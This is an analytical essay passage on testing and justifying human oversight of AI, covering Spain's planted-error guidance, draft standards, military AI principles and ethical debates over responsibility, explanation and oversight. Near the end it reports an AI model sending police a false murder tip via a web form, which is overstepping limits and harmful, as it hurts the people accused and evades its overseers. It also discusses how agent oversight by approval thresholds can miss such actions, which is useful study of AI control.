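In its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, suggests that suppliers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For example, an insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to notice, mark it as an error and enter the right dose. Deployers would use this mode before launch and in training, but never with real patients. AESIA also recommends assessing what people have learned from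 their training, especially when a new version arrives.

This is close to how researchers measure reliance, and it would test much more than a signed training record does. But AESIA doesn't specify how many errors to plant or what score counts as a pass. A doctor who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97% (95% confidence interval). To show with 95% confidence that the doctor catches at least 90% of such errors, the test would need 29 errors, and the doctor would have to catch them all. If one output in ten were wrong, the test would need 290 cases.

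The test would also have to include correct outputs and count how many the doctor rejects, since a doctor who rejects everything would catch every error. People who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, and invented errors may be easier to spot than the system's own.

AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It is wary of having a person review the results only after the system has acted, because some harm is hard to reverse. That concern is fair, but people who have many outputs to check may dismiss them quickly, as the breast radiologists did with their AI's marks.

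European standards bodies are drafting a standard on oversight. If the EU formally adopts it, authorities will presume that a supplier who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published its version of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The draft allows for continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards. It also covers how quickly people have to react and what to do when they cannot intervene in real time. A companion draft covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

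The oversight draft improves on the Act's wording by including one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. But the testing clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain a full procedure for different kinds of work. International guidance on oversight, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), was also still a draft when its consultation ended in February 2026.

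*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes regulators' choice between using checklists and observing overseers at work. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. This requires few resources, but an organisation could satisfy every item and still have overseers who detect no bad outputs. Observation would measure whether overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when they should, and override accurately.

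Such studies need expertise and money, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

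For some outputs, a test would also need an agreed right answer. Examiners can plant an unsuitable insulin dose in a test because doctors agree on what is unsuitable. Planting an unfair hiring recommendation would be harder because fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

### Military principles in Britain and the United States

Because the AI Act excludes military systems, armed forces follow their own rules. The British Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in June 2022. Under the one called "Understanding", "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers have to build in ways to achieve this. Like Article 14, the principle covers both function and output, but it requires that people actually understand them, not just that they be enabled to.

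The ministry explains that "appropriately" means the level of understanding depends on the role. One person may need only a general idea of what AI can do, while another must know where a system should not be used and how it can fail. The ministry accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. In those cases, people must be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is formally accountable.

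JSP 936, a directive from November 2024, turns the principles into rules for defence projects. It covers AI from planning to disposal and makes senior officers responsible for how their organisations apply the principles. The rules are more about who must consider people's understanding of AI, and when, than about what score an operator should reach.

The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, require relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was built and how to operate it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires a readily understandable interface that clearly shows the system's status. It also requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

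To meet that last requirement before 2003, the Army would have had to tell Patriot crews about the classification errors its testers had found. But the directive does not specify how good an operator's judgement must be.

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon puts more emphasis on speed. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI and seeks contracts that allow any lawful use. The strategy did not repeal the weapons directive, so the formal duty to train operators remained. But training and testing take time, and a programme manager under pressure to deliver quickly may cut them first.

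### What would show that each requirement is met

An accepted test would be a published procedure, with a pass mark, that a regulator or military authority recognises as proof. The table lists each requirement with evidence that would be directly relevant to it.

| Requirement | Evidence that would show it | Accepted test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions give accuracy and known limits (Article 13) | The document itself, checked against test results | Inspectors can check the contents, but there is no set test of whether users understand them |
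| Overseers can understand capacities and limits (Article 14) | Overseers predict outputs and likely failures on new cases | None |
| Overseers remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | They reject wrong outputs and accept right ones in a realistic mix | None; AESIA suggests planted errors and the draft European standard has a clause on testing |
| Overseers can interpret outputs (Article 14) | They state what an output means and judge whether it fits the case | None |
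| Overseers can override and stop the system (Article 14) | The controls work, and people use them in time in unannounced drills | Engineers can test the controls, but there is no set test for the people |
| Overseers are competent and have authority and support (Article 26) | Results on the organisation's own cases, and records of overrides and how managers responded | None |
| Staff get help to develop AI literacy (Article 4) | Records of training and other measures | None needed for individuals, since the law sets no level |
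| Affected people get meaningful explanations (Article 86 and the GDPR) | Recipients can say what drove the decision and spot grounds for a challenge | None; authorities and courts judge case by case |
| Relevant people appropriately understand military AI (UK and US) | Operators predict failures and reject false alarms under time pressure | None that is public |

Nearly all the missing tests concern what people understand or do. Inspectors can already check a document or a stop button, and an organisation preparing for December 2027 will find those parts easiest to finish. For the rest, it could start by running its own small trial, using past cases with known answers, including some the system got wrong, to see which of those errors its overseers catch.

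## Ethical arguments for and against requiring understanding

An organisation that pays to test its overseers' understanding needs a reason to think it matters. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several, which don't all support the same requirement. For example, one would require a commander to know where a weapon fails, while another would require a lender to send refused applicants a letter explaining the decision in a way they can use.

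### Someone who can answer for the decision

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to prevent a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

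Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons and they have accepted that process as their own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because they knew what they were relying on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful control.

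The first, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the photographs it received, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and can also see that others may rightly hold them responsible. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets both parts of the condition. The US Army was in a similar position before the Patriot shootings, when its testers knew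 about the classification errors and its crews did not.

The argument from meaningful control supports requiring someone with the authority to keep a system out of unsuitable situations to understand its function. It gives much less support to explaining every output to the operator, because people can be responsible for outcomes they could not control at the time. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering at the moment of a crash and still be responsible, because they chose to drink. Similarly, a commander who knowingly sends a weapon where it is likely to fail can be responsible for an attack without being at the controls. Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon also has it.

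In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines who gets blamed in practice when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had no direct reading of the cooling water in a critical tank. They misjudged the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped. Two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident on human error.

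Technical rules can also shift blame onto the human operator. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the handover still goes badly, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had found a software fault that the technicians had no way to see. Elish expects misplaced blame mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, when the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. A handful of well-known accidents can't show how common misplaced blame is, but in the experiments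 people also assigned extra responsibility to a human who worked with an AI.

Elish's argument is compatible with the tracing condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an organisation fails the condition if the manager it names as responsible can neither understand nor change the system. But organisations may judge their own compliance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a person who is "in the position to understand" the system, and a company could claim this of any operator who had received the manual. A fairer test would assess, before any accident, what the operator could find out and do in the time available. The 737 MAX pilots would fail this test because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

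### What decision-makers owe the people affected

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and eventually execute a man who never learns what he is accused of. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) compares his situation with that of teachers in Washington, D.C. In 2009, the city introduced a statistical model of teacher performance and used it to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its maker kept it secret. Teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

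Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a serious threat, if alternatives would protect that interest less well, and if the burden is tolerable. The interest that explanations protect is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan one's life around them and challenge mistakes. It is strong enough to support a right to explanation only in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and that have power over them, such as courts and many employers, so people have no right to know why an app recommended a film.

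The right entitles people to an explanation of the rules. Vredenburgh thinks they seldom need to know in detail how an institution reached a particular decision. To challenge a decision, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally leads to the result the rule rewards.

Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose (the figures are invented) a fruit picker earns $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The algorithm would assume an income of $1,000 every fortnight, and might demand that the picker repay benefits properly claimed while out of work. Anyone who knows the averaging rule can spot this mistake without knowing how the software processed the picker's file.

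Evidence about a decision is less useful to people without the reasons behind it. After employers had repeatedly turned down Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and if an employer told them that a poor credit score had counted against them, they would probably not know that the employer was treating it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

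A right to explanation would be hard to fulfill. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, few people can use a detailed one, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level account of the rules, which institutions need anyway to coordinate their work, and providing experts to help people for free.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases a right to an explanation of automated decisions would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get what people want from it. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare to support a general right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on science. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The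 Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the kind of explanation people are looking for, and would judge the systems by their outcomes.

Checking outcomes can reveal things that individual explanations can't. A refused loan applicant can't tell from their own letter that people with the same record in another neighbourhood got loans. But a bank with fair averages can still have confused one applicant with someone else, and that applicant can't learn from averages how to qualify next year. Vredenburgh's case is therefore strongest where people need to plan. Mistakes need not be rare when the rule itself is faulty, as the many people wrongly accused by the Australian algorithm show. But an independent auditor who saw the rule could also have found that fault, which gives some support to Karlan and Kugelberg.

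### Tested accuracy in medicine

London (2019) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* that demanding explanations can harm patients. Engineers can explain why an arch will bear a load because they know the relevant causes well, but doctors often lack such knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Convincing theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

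London argues that patients need accurate decisions, and that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing is better evidence of accuracy than a plausible account of why something should work. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because its outputs can be explained therefore puts patients at risk. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for that risk.

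People who argue for requiring understanding often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They did survive more often, but only because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, it might have sent home patients in great danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

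London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. London therefore argues that regulators should limit each system to uses for which tests have shown it works, and that hospitals should compare it with current practice in trials and keep checking it afterwards.

A trial of the actual decision would probably have exposed the asthma problem, but inspecting the model can expose it before any patient is at risk. Software also changes more than drugs do, and an update to a diagnostic aid may make its old test results out of date. Since doctors with an AI often perform differently from the AI alone, a trial has to test the two together.

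London's examples are also compatible with requiring some understanding. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but understands its function in the sense of knowing whom it helps and what dose is dangerous. London's argument counts against requiring a reason for every output, but it makes it more important to know when a system is likely to be wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, similarly finds the case against unexplained systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for every medical AI that lacks explanations.

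London and Vredenburgh disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly discuss different situations. A patient with pneumonia wants the right diagnosis and doesn't need to appeal it. But if a hospital refuses that patient an intensive-care bed because of a risk score, it is applying an institutional rule, and the patient has much the same claim to know that rule as a refused loan applicant does, no matter how accurate the score is.

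### Whether overseers make systems safer

Most official rules on oversight rest on the argument that people should oversee AI systems because the systems make mistakes and people can catch them. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, disputes that people can catch these mistakes. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask (Green, 2021).

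*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparities. Working conditions can also make oversight harder. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that overseers of an automated email service work to a tight schedule and "have many cases to review".

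Green objects on moral grounds that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A rule that puts a person in charge makes a flawed system look safe, so a government agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject. When the system does harm, the agency and the supplier can both blame the overseer, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency in two stages. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

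One reply to doubts about human oversight is that people can sometimes catch a system's errors, as Allegheny County's call screeners did when they investigated families whose risk scores were too low. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day may have the power and the knowledge but be too tired to use them, or care more about finishing the day's scans. Laws that require only training and a stop button don't address fatigue or conflicting priorities.

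*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) replies differently, by expecting less of oversight. It treats human overseers as one layer of protection among several, and counts oversight as effective only if it reduces total harm, counting any that the overseers cause. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a system decides 950 of 1,000 benefit claims correctly. An overseer corrects 15 of the 50 errors but also reverses 38 correct decisions, which raises the total to 73 errors. An agency that reported only the 15 corrections would appear to have a good safeguard. Counting errors is not enough, however, because the oversight might still be worthwhile if those 15 families would have lost their homes and the other 38 only had to wait a week.

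A more serious difficulty for Green is that people can be harmed while the agency gathers its evidence. Officials without an algorithm also make mistakes, and few agencies ever had to prove that their existing procedures worked. If the algorithm and its overseers would wrongly refuse fewer people than officials do now, delaying it means more people are wrongly refused. London's comparison with current practice would be a reasonable standard here, because it would keep Green's demand for evidence without requiring a new system to be nearly perfect. Public approval serves a different purpose. It gives people a say in how the state treats them, but a majority can approve a system whose errors fall mainly on a minority.

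### Winning trust honestly

Designers can make people trust a system without helping them understand it. In the experiments on reliance, adding an explanation, or lengthening one, could make people more willing to believe an answer whether or not it was right. A designer who knows this and adds explanations to increase acceptance is bypassing the user's judgement, even though the user remains responsible for the decision.

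Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracking suggests a way to tell honest explanations from merely persuasive ones. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. By this test, an explanation is merely persuasive if it would have convinced the user equally well had the answer been wrong. The written explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment did badly, because ChatGPT argued for every wrong answer the researchers gave it. The line through a maze did well, because a wrong answer produced a line that visibly crossed a wall.

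*The AI Black Box*, from MGH CLAI, a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, draws a related distinction between two reasons a medical AI model may explain itself. The model may have to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, so the text helps produce the answer. In an easy case, such as an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, it may explain itself only because it has learned to do so. The group considers this second kind of transparency much less stable and warns of "explanation theater".

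People do this too. London points out that people can justify the same decision in many ways after the fact, and a doctor's reassuring manner may persuade a patient to take a medicine that works. Persuasion can also improve decisions on average, because accepting more of a diagnostic aid's outputs helps when most of them are right.

Explanations that persuade doctors to accept an AI aid's readings of scans would work just as well if the aid became less accurate. If a new scanner reduced its accuracy to 40%, the same explanations would lead doctors to accept more wrong outputs than right ones, and nothing in the explanations would warn them. The supplier could instead tell doctors truthfully that the aid is right nine times in ten on scans like theirs. Many would then defer to it more often because of its accuracy, and that reason would no longer hold if the accuracy fell.

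The same standard can apply to human-like manners. A friendly tone may make a system easier to use, and it is not a false statement. But a human-like manner misleads when it suggests an ability that the supplier has no evidence for, as when a chatbot answers a medical question in the confident voice of a specialist.

### Supervising agents or working with them

These arguments are mostly about a person who watches a machine or checks its work. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo call this *supervisory control* in *Human control of AI systems* (2024). The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the results. Besides the fading attention and skills that Bainbridge described, Tsamados and colleagues find that supervisors can't easily reassign tasks when circumstances change. Organisations often respond to a failed intervention by automating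 more, which makes the next intervention harder.

Large general-purpose models make supervision harder because they are less predictable, take instructions in ordinary conversation, and change whenever their suppliers update them. Tsamados and colleagues therefore recommend human–machine teaming, in which control comes from people and AI working together.

Regular exchanges with an AI system may well keep a person better informed than passively watching it. But shared control doesn't settle who answers for the result, and it could enlarge the "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over. A programmer who has exchanged messages with a coding agent all day will appear to have contributed to everything it did, including changes the programmer never saw. Someone still needs the knowledge and authority to stop the work, whether the organisation calls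 the arrangement supervision or teamwork.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching oversight to the stakes. Having a person approve each action gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and people start approving without checking when there are too many actions. The paper therefore recommends individual approval only for actions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. If an agent takes 600 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, approving them all would take a person ten hours, but approving the most important 5% would take half an hour.

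The weak point is deciding which actions belong in that 5%. One of Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip about a murder by filling in a web form, an action that looks trivial. A rule based on the value of a transaction would not have stopped it.

The overseers also have interests. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that researchers have given too little attention to oversight as a job. An organisation that pays someone to approve hundreds of actions a day, and blames them for the one they should have refused, treats them badly even if the arrangement prevents some harm.

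Bryson (2026), in *Human-Centred Control of AI Is Both Possible and Necessary*, a chapter for NATO members and their partners, is confident that people can keep control of AI. Whether they can depends partly on how well particular arrangements work, which researchers have begun to measure. For example, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, studied how a team's design affects human control when an AI helps decide which patients to treat first in a pandemic.

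### Disagreements about facts and about values

Each of these disputes combines a question that research could help to answer with one that it could not.

| Dispute | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Could the operator have understood the problem and changed the outcome in time? | Must someone always answer for serious harm, even if nobody was careless? |
| Right to an explanation | How many wrong decisions do people overturn only because they received one? | How many such cases would justify a duty on every powerful institution? |
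| Explanation or accuracy in medicine | Which system leads to better care when doctors use it? | How much accuracy, if any, should patients give up in order to know the reasons? |
| Human oversight | Do overseers prevent more harm than they cause? | Who should bear the risk while nobody knows? |
| Persuasive explanations | Do they make people accept more wrong answers? | Is it wrong to win trust without informing people, if decisions improve? |

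People can support the same policy for different reasons and not notice until the facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two of the objections to autonomous weapons. Some critics object that the weapons can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. Others, including the Holy See, hold that no machine, however advanced, should control whether a person lives or dies. Both groups can support a ban today, but only the first would have to reconsider if a weapon were shown to make fewer such mistakes than soldiers do.
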